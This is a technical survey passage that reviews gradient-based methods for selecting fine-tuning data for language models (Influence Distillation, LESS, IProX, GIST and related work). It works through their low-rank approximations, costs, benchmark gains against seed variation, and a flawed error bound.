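Random projection works even when all the gradients are perpendicular to one another, but landmarks would fail completely in that case, because no weighted sum of 4,096 of the gradients would resemble any of the others. Accurate recovery from landmarks is therefore evidence that the gradient matrix has low-rank structure, while accurate random projection is not.

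### The Nyström approximation

The standard version of this idea is the Nyström approximation, which estimates a large table of inner products from a few of its columns. Let kᵢ be the list of inner products between gradient i and each landmark gradient, and let K be the table of inner products among the landmarks themselves. The estimate for any pair of gradients is

gᵢ · gⱼ ≈ kᵢ · K⁻¹kⱼ.

This is equivalent to projecting both gradients onto the span of the landmarks and taking the inner product of the projections. The error is the inner product of the parts outside the span. Suppose the only landmark is (1, 0) and the two gradients are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The true inner product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The landmark captures only the first coordinate, so the estimate is 0.48.

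The total error depends on how much of the gradients' energy lies outside the span of the landmarks. For any ℓ landmarks, this is at least the energy in the singular values after the ℓ-th. For the small spectrum of 90, 9 and 1, one landmark leaves at least 10% of the energy and two leave at least 1%. If the k^−0.6 law from private fine-tuning held for 200,000 gradients, even the best 4,096 directions would leave about 10%.

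Random landmarks do worse than the best directions, partly because they can miss rare directions. If 20 examples in a pool of 200,000 share a direction that no other example has, a random set of 4,096 landmarks has a 66% chance of including none of them, in which case the estimates miss that direction entirely.

The Nyström approximation saves computation when inner products are easy to compute. With gradients, however, finding kᵢ requires the gradient of example i, which the method is meant to avoid computing. A landmark method for gradients therefore needs another way to find the weights.

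### Influence Distillation step by step

Nikdan and colleagues get the weights from a cheaper description of each example. Their method, Influence Distillation, selects fine-tuning data for a target task, given between 8 and 500 examples of that task. In the main experiments it picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, which they drew at random from the instruction dataset Tulu V2. It works as follows:

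1. Fine-tune the model briefly on 10,000 random examples. The next steps use the resulting weights, and the final training run starts again from the original ones.
2. Compute a cheap embedding (a list of numbers that describes the example) for everything in the pool.
3. Choose 4,096 landmarks at random, compute their gradients, project them to 131,072 numbers and scale them to length one.
4. For each example, find coefficients that approximately reproduce its embedding as a weighted sum of the landmarks' embeddings.
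5. Score the landmarks against each target example by cosine similarity, and apply the coefficients to these scores.
6. Go through the target examples repeatedly, each time taking the highest-scoring training example, until there are 10,000.

Step 5 computes each example's score from the landmark scores, without constructing an estimated gradient. If the estimate for example i is a sum of landmark gradients gⱼ with coefficients cᵢⱼ, its inner product with a target gradient h is the sum of cᵢⱼ(gⱼ · h). For example, if two landmarks score 0.5 and −0.1, an example with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 on them scores 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The projected landmark gradients take 1.1 GB at two bytes per number, compared with 52 GB for gradients of the same length for the whole pool.

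The embedding is a Jacobian-vector product, which measures how fast a model's output changes as its weights move in a given direction. Computing it takes a forward pass but not the backward pass that a gradient requires. Nikdan and colleagues move the weights of the first four transformer blocks in a random direction and record the change in the logits computed from the fourth block's output.

The method averages the results for two random directions. Because the product is linear in the direction, a single product with the average of the two directions, which is itself a random direction, would give the same result. The second direction therefore adds no information as the formula is written. The paper's compute estimates are consistent with using one product per example.

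The formula also leaves out the loss, so a Jacobian-vector product reflects how the model processes the text but not how its prediction differs from the desired answer. It covers only four of the 32 blocks in Llama 2 7B.

They find the coefficients with kernel ridge regression, which allows for curved relationships between embeddings and penalises large coefficients. The penalty matters because they shorten the embeddings to 4,096 numbers. With as many landmarks as numbers per embedding, ordinary linear regression could normally reproduce every embedding exactly, even if the same coefficients estimated the gradients poorly.

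### From weights to a ranking

The method is named after a more ambitious version, which weights each training example to lower the target loss after one training step. In a test with linear regression, unconstrained weights helped for just one step because they suited only the current parameters. The final version requires nonnegative weights with a fixed sum and adds a penalty that spreads the weight over more examples.

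The original formula also included the curvature of the target loss. Nikdan and colleagues drop this term because they fine-tune at a learning rate of 0.00002, and in a small test with Qwen2.5 1.5B they found the term negligible at rates up to 0.0001. Without it, the solution gives positive weights to the examples with the highest scores and zero to all others. They set the penalty strength so that exactly the desired number of examples get positive weights.

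They then train on the chosen examples without the weights. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, using the weights reduced the average gain over random selection from 1.93 to 1.48 percentage points. In practice, the method therefore ranks examples by estimated cosine similarity to the target gradients.

### Why the model needs a warm-up

The scores come from gradients at one set of weights, but the model trains on the selected data for many steps, so the scores are useful only if gradients keep roughly the same direction during training. To check this, Nikdan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 random examples for two epochs and saved the model every ten steps. They then compared gradients at different checkpoints, both for 1,000 held-out examples and for examples from the target tasks. The gradients changed direction substantially during the first steps, then stabilised quickly.

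This supports a short warm-up, though the gradients may be more stable later partly because the steps are smaller. The learning rate in their main experiments falls steadily towards zero, and if they used the same schedule here, the last checkpoints would have nearly identical weights. They expect gradients to shift more during pretraining, which is much longer, so a single round of selection would probably not be enough there.

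### Cost

Nikdan and colleagues estimate compute by counting a backward pass as two forward passes, and a Jacobian-vector product as two forward passes through the same blocks. The table applies their rule to Llama 2 7B, under the assumption that all examples are equally long. The unit is one forward pass through the whole model.

| Computation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Embeddings for 200,000 examples | 50,000 |
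| Gradients for 4,096 landmarks | 12,288 |
| Influence Distillation, total | 62,288 |
| RDS+ | 200,000 |
| Gradients for all 200,000 examples | 600,000 |

RDS+, the strongest baseline, compares examples by a weighted average of the model's last hidden states, so it needs one forward pass per example. Influence Distillation takes about a third as much computation as RDS+ and a tenth as much as computing every gradient. Most of that computation goes into the embeddings, so using fewer landmarks would save little.

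These totals exclude the warm-up, one pass over 10,000 examples, which takes another 30,000 units. Including it would reduce the advantage over RDS+ from 3.2-fold to 2.2-fold. The authors argue that the warm-up could be shorter and that its share of the total becomes negligible for larger pools. The second point is right if the warm-up stays the same size, because the embeddings alone would take 500,000 units for two million examples.

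### Results on four models

Nikdan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the selected examples and tested it on six tasks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, reasoning, programming and two kinds of reading comprehension. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning on 10,000 random examples.

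| Model | RDS+ | Influence Distillation | All the data | Selection cost of RDS+ relative to Influence Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.85 | +2.30 | +2.30 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.65 | +0.77 | +0.98 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +4.28 | +6.52 | +7.00 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.28 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 3.5 |

Influence Distillation had a higher average than RDS+ on three models, but a lower one on Llama 3.2 3B. On that model, RDS+ scored higher on four of the six tasks. Its largest lead was in programming, at 60.6% against 55.4%, a difference of about eight of the 148 test questions. Influence Distillation did slightly worse than random selection on that task.

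The large gain on Qwen2.5 1.5B comes almost entirely from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where accuracy was 16.5% with random data and 54.4% with Influence Distillation, with a standard deviation of 13 points between seeds. The average gain on the other five tasks was 0.2 points. On Qwen2.5 3B, neither the selection methods nor training on all the data changed the average by as much as half a point, so those results are of little use for comparing the methods.

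The 0.45-point lead over RDS+ on Llama 2 7B may also be noise. The authors report that accuracy improves with more landmarks and overtakes RDS+ beyond 2,048. But in their test of weighted training, the unweighted version gained 1.93 points with 8,192 landmarks, less than the 2.30 points gained with 4,096. Since doubling the landmarks can appear to reduce the gain by about 0.4 points, a difference of that size between methods means little. The evidence that Influence Distillation selects better data than RDS+ is therefore weaker than the evidence that it selects data about as well with less computation.

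### What 4,096 landmarks recover

The most direct evidence about rank comes from a separate test on Llama 2 7B. Nikdan and colleagues computed the gradients of 200,000 examples and used them as the embeddings. This saves no computation, but it shows how well landmarks could do with ideal embeddings. The average cosine similarity between estimated and true gradients passed 0.9 with just over 4,096 landmarks, and they conclude that the gradients are approximately low-rank.

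A cosine of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because it leaves 19% of a gradient's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). More importantly, every gradient had first been projected to 8,192 numbers, so 4,096 landmarks span half of the available dimensions. If the gradients pointed in random directions, the landmarks would still capture half of each one's squared length, which gives a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71. With 8,192 landmarks, recovery could be perfect even for data with no structure.

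The measured value is well above 0.71, so the gradients do share directions. How much they share is harder to say. Suppose that a fraction s of each gradient's squared length lies in a few common directions, and the rest lies in a direction private to that example. After projection, the landmarks capture nearly all of the common part and, by chance, half of the private part. The captured share is

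s + (1 − s)/2,

which equals 0.81 when s is 0.62. In the original space of seven billion coordinates, the chance overlap disappears and the landmarks capture only the common 62%. The cosine there would be about 0.79, with 38% of the squared length unexplained.

Real gradients may not follow this model, but the calculation shows that the cosine after projection can be 0.9 even when the full gradients are recovered much less accurately. A longer projection would remove most of this doubt. With a projection to 131,072 numbers, the length the method uses for landmark gradients, random directions would give a cosine of only 0.18.

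The test also does not subtract the mean gradient. In the model above, the common part could be a single direction that every gradient shares, which would raise every cosine without affecting which data the method selects. A test with centred gradients would show whether the landmarks also recover the differences between examples.

### Recovery from cheap embeddings

The 0.9 figure relies on the true gradients, which are unavailable when Influence Distillation is used in practice. With Jacobian-vector embeddings, recovery was much weaker, though still better than with the hidden-state embeddings from RDS+ or with two general text-embedding models, NV-Embed-v2 and GTR-base. Nikdan and colleagues say they don't expect accurate recovery, and argue that weak recovery is enough to choose similar data.

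They tested this by selecting data for Llama 2 7B with each kind of embedding, using 4,096 landmarks. True gradients gave 43.7% on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 84.5% on SQuAD, compared with 43.2% and 83.2% for the Jacobian-vector embeddings. Most differences across the six tasks were within the variation between seeds, although the result for true gradients comes from one seed. GTR-base did consistently worse than both.

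So the final accuracy changed little between good and poor recovery of the gradients. This helps save computation, but it makes successful data selection weak evidence of low rank, because a method can find useful training data with estimates that miss most of each gradient.

### An error bound that doesn't hold

Nikdan and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why weak recovery is enough. It assumes that the estimated gradients are unbiased, meaning correct on average, and that rotating all the true gradients rotates the estimates in the same way. Let Δ² be the average squared error of the estimated gradients and d the number of parameters. The theorem states that the average squared error of the scores is then at most

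Δ² ÷ d.

For a model with seven billion parameters, this would make the scores almost perfect even if every estimated gradient were badly wrong. The bound would also tighten if we added a billion parameters that never affect the output, even though the gradients and scores would stay the same.

A simple example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the estimate is either 1.5 or 0.5 times the true gradient, with equal probability. It is correct on average and rotates with the gradient, and its squared error is always 0.25 for a gradient of length one. If the target gradient equals the training gradient, the true score is 1 and the estimated score is 1.5 or 0.5. The squared error of the score is therefore also 0.25, but the theorem's upper bound is 0.25 divided by seven billion.

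The mistake is in the step meant to randomize the errors' directions. If the target is fixed and an error is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared inner product with the target averages Δ²/d. Real errors point in some directions more often than others, so the proof applies a random rotation to spread them out. But it applies the same rotation to the target, which leaves the inner product between error and target unchanged.

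This proof is in the May 2025 preprint. Nikdan and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025 with the same abstract, which calls the framework "mathematically-justified". The theorem's failure doesn't affect the experiments, but it removes the stated reason to expect similar results on other data.

The assumption that the estimates are unbiased is also doubtful. Projecting a gradient onto the landmarks' span shortens it unless it already lies there, and the ridge regression penalty shrinks the estimate further. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor would preserve the ranking, but estimates shrink more for examples that resemble few landmarks.

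### Which errors change the scores

A weaker guarantee holds, and it shows why shared directions matter. If the estimate of a training gradient is its exact projection onto the landmarks' span, the error is perpendicular to that span, so only the part of the target gradient outside the span can affect the error in the score. The score error is at most the product of the lengths of the two gradients' parts outside the span. If 19% of each gradient's squared length lies outside, the score error is at most √0.19 × √0.19 = 0.19 times the product of the gradients' full lengths.

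An error of 0.19 would be too large when the useful scores are below 0.1, but this is a worst case and the actual error may be far smaller. If the part of a training gradient that the landmarks miss is unique to that example, it is perpendicular to the target gradient and adds nothing to the true score, so leaving it out causes no error. Landmarks can therefore miss a large share of every gradient and still rank the examples well, as long as the training and target gradients have little in common outside the landmarks' span.

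The error is dangerous when the target task does depend on the rare direction shared by the 20 examples. These may be the most useful examples in the pool, but if none of them is a landmark, their scores won't reflect what makes them useful. The average cosine could still be high despite this problem, because the 20 examples make up only 0.01% of the data.

Coefficients computed from embeddings that take little compute to produce can put the wrong weight on a landmark that is very similar to the target, which creates an error inside the span of the landmark gradients. The quality of the scores then depends on whether examples with similar Jacobian-vector products also have similar gradients. Nikdan and colleagues tried choosing landmarks by clustering and by leverage scores, which favour unusual examples, and found that random landmarks performed comparably. This may mean that the embeddings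 limit the quality of the scores more than the choice of landmarks does, but the same result would follow if the target tasks didn't depend on unusual examples.

### Matching the moments of the gradients

Landmarks represent the other examples only while the method computes scores. Earlier work looked for a small set of examples that could replace the rest in training. *Sketchy Moment Matching* (Dong, Phan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) analyses this problem under the kernel view of fine-tuning and proves that the expected error of a model trained on n selected examples is at most the sum of two terms.

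The first term, the variance, comes from label noise and is large when the selected examples cover an important direction too thinly. The second term, the bias, is proportional to the gradient energy outside a subspace that the selected examples span. The same energy determines the Nyström error, and here it limits what a model can learn from the selected data.

The bias and variance terms can favour different examples. In an illustration with three clusters of gradients, a method that reduces only variance samples mostly from the widely spread clusters and may skip a compact one, so the model never learns that cluster's direction. A method that reduces only bias samples all three equally, even though the spread-out clusters need more examples.

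Dong and colleagues randomly project the gradients, then choose examples whose second moments in the projected space (the average of each gradient's outer product with itself) match those of the whole dataset. According to their theory, the error can fall in proportion to r/n, regardless of the number of parameters. Here r is the "intrinsic dimension" of the gradients, the smallest number of directions that leaves out at most 1/N of the energy, where N is the size of the full dataset. The intrinsic dimension in Aghajanyan's experiments is a different quantity.

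The theorem assumes an intrinsic dimension far below the number of examples. This condition is strict, and gradients can fail it even when they are concentrated enough to compress roughly. A spectrum that follows the k^−0.6 law from private fine-tuning has a stable rank of 4.5 over 2,000 gradients, but its intrinsic dimension by this definition is about 1,980, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee for it.

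Moment matching also has a different purpose from Influence Distillation. It aims to represent the whole dataset, and it uses gradients of the model's output, which require neither labels nor a target task. It doesn't save gradient computation, because it projects every candidate's gradients. Its experiments use image tasks, so its value for language models is unclear.

### Cheaper gradients from a smaller model

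A third way to save computation is to reduce the work needed for each gradient. Developers sometimes select data with a small model from the same family as the one they want to train. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the small model, or proxy, from the large one. Its method, IProX, replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thinner matrices. The low-rank object here is the weight matrix, whose rank need not be related to the rank of the gradients.

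The usual way to approximate W by a matrix Ŵ of lower rank is to keep its largest singular values. This minimises the error in the weights but not in the influence scores. Chen and colleagues minimise the size of

E^½ (W − Ŵ) A^½,

where A is the average outer product of the layer's input with itself, and E is the same for the errors from backpropagation. The formula penalises changes to W most where inputs and errors are large. For example, suppose W is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and the second input is typically ten times as large as the first. Ordinary truncation to rank one keeps the 3. Weighting by the inputs turns the entries into 3 and 20, so IProX keeps the 2.

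After this compression, the proxy is briefly trained to match both the gradients and the output probabilities of the original model. Compression and training together use 1% of the candidate data.

The ranks are not especially low. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, removing 70% of the weights leaves a rank of about 614. The paper cites evidence that model quality drops sharply when the rank falls below about a tenth of its original value. The method leaves the embedding and output layers uncompressed.

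They used the proxies to select 5% of Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and trained the original models on that subset. The table shows the trained models' average scores on three benchmarks, depending on which model computed the gradients.

| Model to train | The model itself | Small model from the same family | IProX, 30% removed | IProX, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
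| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 | 48.97 | 47.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 | 47.06 | 45.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 | 65.32 | 64.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 | 61.62 | 60.43 |

IProX beat the small model from the same family in every row of the tables, but its proxies were often larger. The fairest comparisons are between models of similar size, where its advantage is smaller. For Llama, the most compressed proxy, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.2 points more than the 1-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3, a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy scored 0.4 points more than the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The tables don't include random selection, so they don't show how much any of these methods improves on it.

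On Llama 3.2 3B, computing influence scores took about 90 minutes with the model itself, 40 with the one-billion-parameter model, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the proxy. Both alternatives therefore cut the time by about half, much less than landmarks can on a large pool. The two approaches could be combined by using a proxy to compute the landmarks' gradients.

Chen and colleagues also tried a method closer to the landmark approach. They computed influence scores with the original model for 1% of the data, about 150 examples, and trained a small model to predict the rest. On Llama 3.2 3B, this method averaged 45.70, more than three points below the least compressed version of IProX. Because the small model had so few examples to learn from, the result is weak evidence about how a method with thousands of landmarks would perform.

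Replacing the weighted compression with ordinary truncation lowered the average score on Llama by 2.3 to 2.6 points, so the weighting seems to matter. The theory behind it is less secure because it assumes that, for almost every example, the cosine similarity between the change in a layer's output and the error vector at that layer has an absolute value above some fixed positive minimum. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so there is no general reason for this assumption to hold.

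For Gemma, all the proxies selected better data than the model they approximate. A proxy that reproduced the original scores perfectly would select the same examples and, apart from chance, get the same result. The gains must come from chance or from useful differences between the two sets of scores, so benchmark accuracy does not measure how closely a proxy reproduces the original scores. Chen and colleagues measured this directly in a four-layer network trained on synthetic data. As they removed more weights, ordinary truncation changed the ranking of influence scores long before it noticeably raised the loss, while the weighted version preserved the ranking much better.

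## Retraining tests of gradient-based data selection

Researchers have to retrain models to measure the validity of influence scores, meaning how well the scores match the effects of training on an example. They can measure a compressed score's fidelity, or how well it matches the full score, without training any new models. But a compressed score with almost perfect fidelity can still be useless if the full score predicts the effects of training poorly.

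Computing the linear datamodeling score requires training hundreds of models, so most studies of large language models use a test that needs less compute. It compares the benchmark accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the highest-scoring few percent of the data with that of a model fine-tuned on a random sample of the same size. This tests only the top of the ranking, and the result also depends on the rule that turns scores into a dataset.

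### LESS step by step

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, described the method that most later studies use as a baseline. It selects fine-tuning data from a pool of about 270,000 instructions and answers. A few examples represent the target task, such as nine for TydiQA, a reading-comprehension test in nine languages, and 285 for MMLU. The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save the weights and Adam's running averages after each epoch.
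2. At each of these four checkpoints, compute every pool example's gradient for the LoRA weights only. For Llama 2 7B, that is 135 million numbers, about 2% of the model.
3. Use the saved averages to convert each gradient into the step Adam would take on that example.
4. Project the result to 8,192 numbers with a matrix of random signs.
5. Average the projected gradients of the target examples within each subtask, such as one language in TydiQA. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and each pool example's projected step, then add up the four checkpoints, weighted by learning rate.
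6. Give each pool example its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5%.

Step 3 accounts for how Adam rescales each coordinate. If an example's gradient is (1, 0.1) and the typical sizes of the two coordinates are 10 and 0.1, Adam's step is roughly (0.1, 1), so the second coordinate matters most. In practice, this adjustment helps little. When Xia and colleagues used the whole pool for the warm-up, selection with adjusted gradients averaged 50.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for plain gradients and 46.0% for random selection.

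The warm-up matters much more. Training on data selected with plain gradients from the pretrained Llama 2 7B gave an average of 46.2%, about the same as random selection. Using one warm-up checkpoint raised the average to 47.8%, and using four raised it to 49.3%. Reducing the projection from 8,192 to 1,024 dimensions lowered the average by 1.3 points in a single run.

### Gains compared with variation between seeds

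The table shows accuracy, or the F1 score for TydiQA, with 5% of the data. The margins are standard errors calculated from the reported spread across three runs.

| Model | Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random | LESS | All data | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 3.7 ± 0.4 |
| | TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 3.5 ± 0.5 |
| | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 2.6 ± 0.5 |
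| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
| | TydiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 1.6 ± 0.8 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 3.6 ± 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 1.8 ± 0.2 |
| | TydiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 3.4 ± 1.4 |
| | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |

With three runs per method, a gain needs to be at least about three standard errors to be convincing, and five of the nine gains are that large. The average gain is 2.5 points, and four gains fall below the "2 to 5 points" that Xia and colleagues claim in the text. On MMLU, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B scored higher before fine-tuning than after training on data from LESS, so in those two cases better selection only reduced the harm from fine-tuning.

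The scores can come from a different model than the one being trained. Examples chosen with Llama 2 7B's gradients worked about as well for Mistral 7B as those chosen with Mistral's own, and slightly better on average for Llama 2 13B than those chosen with its own. But in single runs on TydiQA, data chosen with small Pythia models improved Llama 2 7B little or not at all over random selection.

### Short answers have larger gradients

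LESS uses cosine similarity because the loss on an example is an average over its answer tokens, and averaging partly cancels token gradients that point in different directions, so longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. If token gradients were perpendicular and had equal norms, the gradient of a 4-token answer would have five times the norm of the gradient of a 100-token answer.

Ranking by inner product therefore favours short answers. When Xia and colleagues tried it, the selected answers averaged 11 to 20 tokens, compared with 105 in a random sample, and models trained on them scored 45.7% on average, slightly below random selection. Cosine similarity raised the average by 3.6 points, to 49.3%.

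### A comparison with hidden states

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LESS against RDS+, the hidden-state method used as a baseline for Influence Distillation. RDS+ averages hidden states, giving the i-th token weight i so that later tokens count more. Like Influence Distillation, it goes through the target examples in turn and takes the best remaining match for each.

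In one comparison, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned for each of seven tasks on 10,000 examples selected from 200,000. RDS+ averaged 46.4, LESS 44.2, and random selection 40.9, or 42.2 when the sample drew equally on each source. Nearly four-fifths of RDS+'s lead over LESS came from one programming test with 148 problems, on which RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.6. Each figure for LESS and RDS+ comes from a single run, so a difference that small could easily be noise.

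The larger test used a pool of 5.8 million examples. RDS+ improved to 50.5, while four of the seven methods tested at both sizes did worse than with the small pool. Ivison and colleagues did not test LESS on the larger pool because its three gradients per example take about nine times as much computation as one forward pass, which was more than they had available. The study therefore shows that RDS+ scales well and that LESS is hard to run at that scale, but not which would select better data there. Even with RDS+, the gains justified the computation used for selection only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more.

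*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient-based scores (LESS) with representation-based scores (RDS+ and text embeddings) under the same selection rule, using three seeds and 500 to 10,000 selected examples. With Llama 2 7B and the Tulu V2 data, LESS did best on three of five tasks and RDS+ on one, and random selection was competitive on the programming test. With a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and text embeddings matched or beat LESS, so the best method depends on the pool. Random selection often caught up as the number of selected examples grew.

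LESS beat RDS+ on TydiQA in two studies, by 5.2 points in Ivison and colleagues' test and by 4.5 to 5.2 points on three models in *GIST* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026). An example from Xia and colleagues suggests why. For a question in Bengali, LESS chose an English question with a passage containing the answer, so its gradients seem to have matched the task. An earlier hidden-state method seems to have matched the language instead, choosing a Bengali text labelled for hate speech.

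Hidden-state methods have also improved since. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports average gains of 0.7 to 1.5 points over RDS+ when choosing 70,000 or 100,000 examples from two million.

### Some tasks receive higher scores

The mean training gradient m doesn't affect the ranking for a single target, but it does when there are several, because m · h differs between target gradients h and LESS ranks examples by their highest score on any target.

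Suppose scores on task A average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and scores on task B average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02. LESS would select an example that scores 0.29 on A over one that scores 0.10 on B, even though the first is only one standard deviation above its task's average and the second is four above.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found this problem when selecting one dataset for seven benchmarks. LESS chose many examples for MMLU, which received the highest average influence scores, but at larger budgets the trained model did slightly worse on MMLU than with random data. Short answers partly explain the high scores. Among six of the seven tasks, those with shorter answers received higher scores, even though LESS had already rescaled the gradients.

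BIDS, the proposed fix, standardizes the scores for each target example by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then builds the dataset one example at a time, each time adding the one whose score on any single target most exceeds the current selection's average for that target. The table shows average results for Llama 3 8B.

| Selection method | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
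|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LESS | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Rescaled scores only | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

BIDS gained 0.7 to 1.6 points over LESS and 0.4 to 1.2 over random selection. These results include no measure of variation between seeds, so the smaller gains may be noise. Dai and colleagues also report that training on 15% of the data for four epochs scored 47.1, compared with 46.9 for the full dataset. That advantage comes from an instruction-following benchmark, and the full dataset averaged 0.8 points higher on the other six benchmarks.

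### Interactions between parameters

Adam rescales each coordinate separately, but the curvature matrix also has off-diagonal entries, which describe how changing one weight alters the slope along another. Min and colleagues prove that such interactions between the original weights can carry over to LoRA's matrices. They argue that LESS scores examples incorrectly because it omits these interactions.

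For example, suppose the curvature matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.9 in the other two, and the target gradient is (1, 0). Scaling by the diagonal gives training gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score, 1. Scaling by the full inverse gives them scores of 0.53 and 10.

GIST, their alternative, stacks the gradients of the target examples and finds the leading singular directions. It projects each training gradient onto these directions and ranks the training examples by cosine similarity in that subspace. Because a direction can mix many coordinates, this can account for interactions between them, but it doesn't approximate the inverse. In the example, the steepest direction is (1, 1). If GIST used only that direction, it would keep the first training gradient and discard the second, which has a much higher score under the full formula. Any improvement from GIST may therefore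 have another cause, such as removing noise.

Min and colleagues compared GIST with LESS by selecting 5% of the same pool for three models and the three benchmarks in the LESS paper. GIST's average was higher than LESS's by 0.3 points for Llama 2 7B, 1.2 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. All nine of GIST's gains over random selection exceed three standard errors, but only two of its nine differences from LESS do, both on Llama 3.2 3B. On MMLU with that model, the much simpler rule of taking the longest examples scored 57.6, compared with 56.5 for LESS and 56.1 for GIST.

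The savings in compute and storage are clearer. GIST uses one checkpoint instead of four, which cuts gradient computation from 48 GPU-hours to 12, and it needs 217 MB of storage for Qwen instead of 75 GB. But its stored values are useful for only one target task, whereas LESS can reuse its projected gradients for new tasks.

The study also measured the spectrum of per-example gradients for 285 MMLU questions on Llama 2 7B and found that 150 directions held 95% of the energy. A flat spectrum would need 271 directions, so these gradients share directions, but the concentration is moderate. The questions have one-letter answers, which may make their gradients more alike than those of open-ended instructions.

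### Selecting similar examples repeatedly

LESS scores each example separately, so near-duplicates of a high-scoring example also score highly. In *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty for similarity to the examples already chosen. This makes the objective submodular, meaning that an example adds less value as the selected set grows.

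Suppose two near-duplicates score 0.9, a third example scores 0.7, and the penalty is half an example's similarity to those already in the set. Once one duplicate is in the set, the other has a similarity of 0.95, so its score falls to 0.9 − 0.475 = 0.425. The third example has a similarity of 0.1, so its score falls only to 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, and it is chosen next.

The QSGS method also adds up to ten synthetic examples to cover target directions that the selection misses. On MMLU with Llama 2 7B, it beat LESS by 0.9 points with 5% of the data, 2.2 with 1% and 2.7 with 0.5%. Across three models and three benchmarks, it beat LESS by an average of 1.6 points with 0.5% of the data (about 1,350 examples), and five of the nine differences exceed three standard errors. At the same size, LESS beat random selection by an average of 1.2 points, but only three of the nine gains exceed three standard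 errors.

In an ablation on MMLU, the similarity penalty raised accuracy from 45.9 to 47.4, and the synthetic examples added another 0.5. But computing the penalty from full gradients instead of projected ones gave only 45.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that full gradients are too close to perpendicular for the penalty to have any effect. This explanation is doubtful, because random projection preserves cosine similarities on average, and a penalty with no effect should have given 45.9. If the exact penalty does worse than a noisy version, removing redundancy may not fully explain the gain.

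The BBH results for three older baselines at 0.5% are identical to those Xia and colleagues reported at 5%, so they may not come from runs at 0.5%. QSGS matched training on the full dataset on MMLU with Mistral 7B, but both scored 60.4, two points less than the model scored without fine-tuning in Xia and colleagues' tests.

### Different rankings, similar results

In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gradient of the output layer alone could replace the full gradient. This gradient depends on the last hidden states and the errors in the predicted probabilities. A forward pass produces both, so the method needs no backpropagation and takes about a tenth of the computation of LESS.

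The output-layer scores ranked individual examples differently than full gradients did. Yet across 60 combinations of model, task and dataset size, accuracy after training on LESSER's selections differed by an average of only 1.3 points from accuracy with LESS's selections, and 2.6 points from accuracy with random data. These are averages of absolute differences, so they show how similar the results were, not which method did better. LESSER also skipped the warm-up, so the two methods differ in more than the layer they use.

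Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing the average gradients of the selected sets. After centring, the average gradients of LESSER's sets had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with those of LESS's sets, compared with 0.03 for RDS+. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each example, so two sets can push the weights in similar directions even if the methods rank individual examples differently. But this similarity isn't necessary for good results, since RDS+ often selects useful data without it. A score that works for choosing thousands of examples may still be poor at identifying which example caused a particular answer.

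### Do influence functions work on language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse curvature matrix, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the weak link between changes in a model's weights and changes in its behaviour.

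*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found the estimates competitive with those of much slower iterative methods. This agreement is evidence that the faster method computes influence scores accurately, but both methods could still predict the results of retraining poorly.

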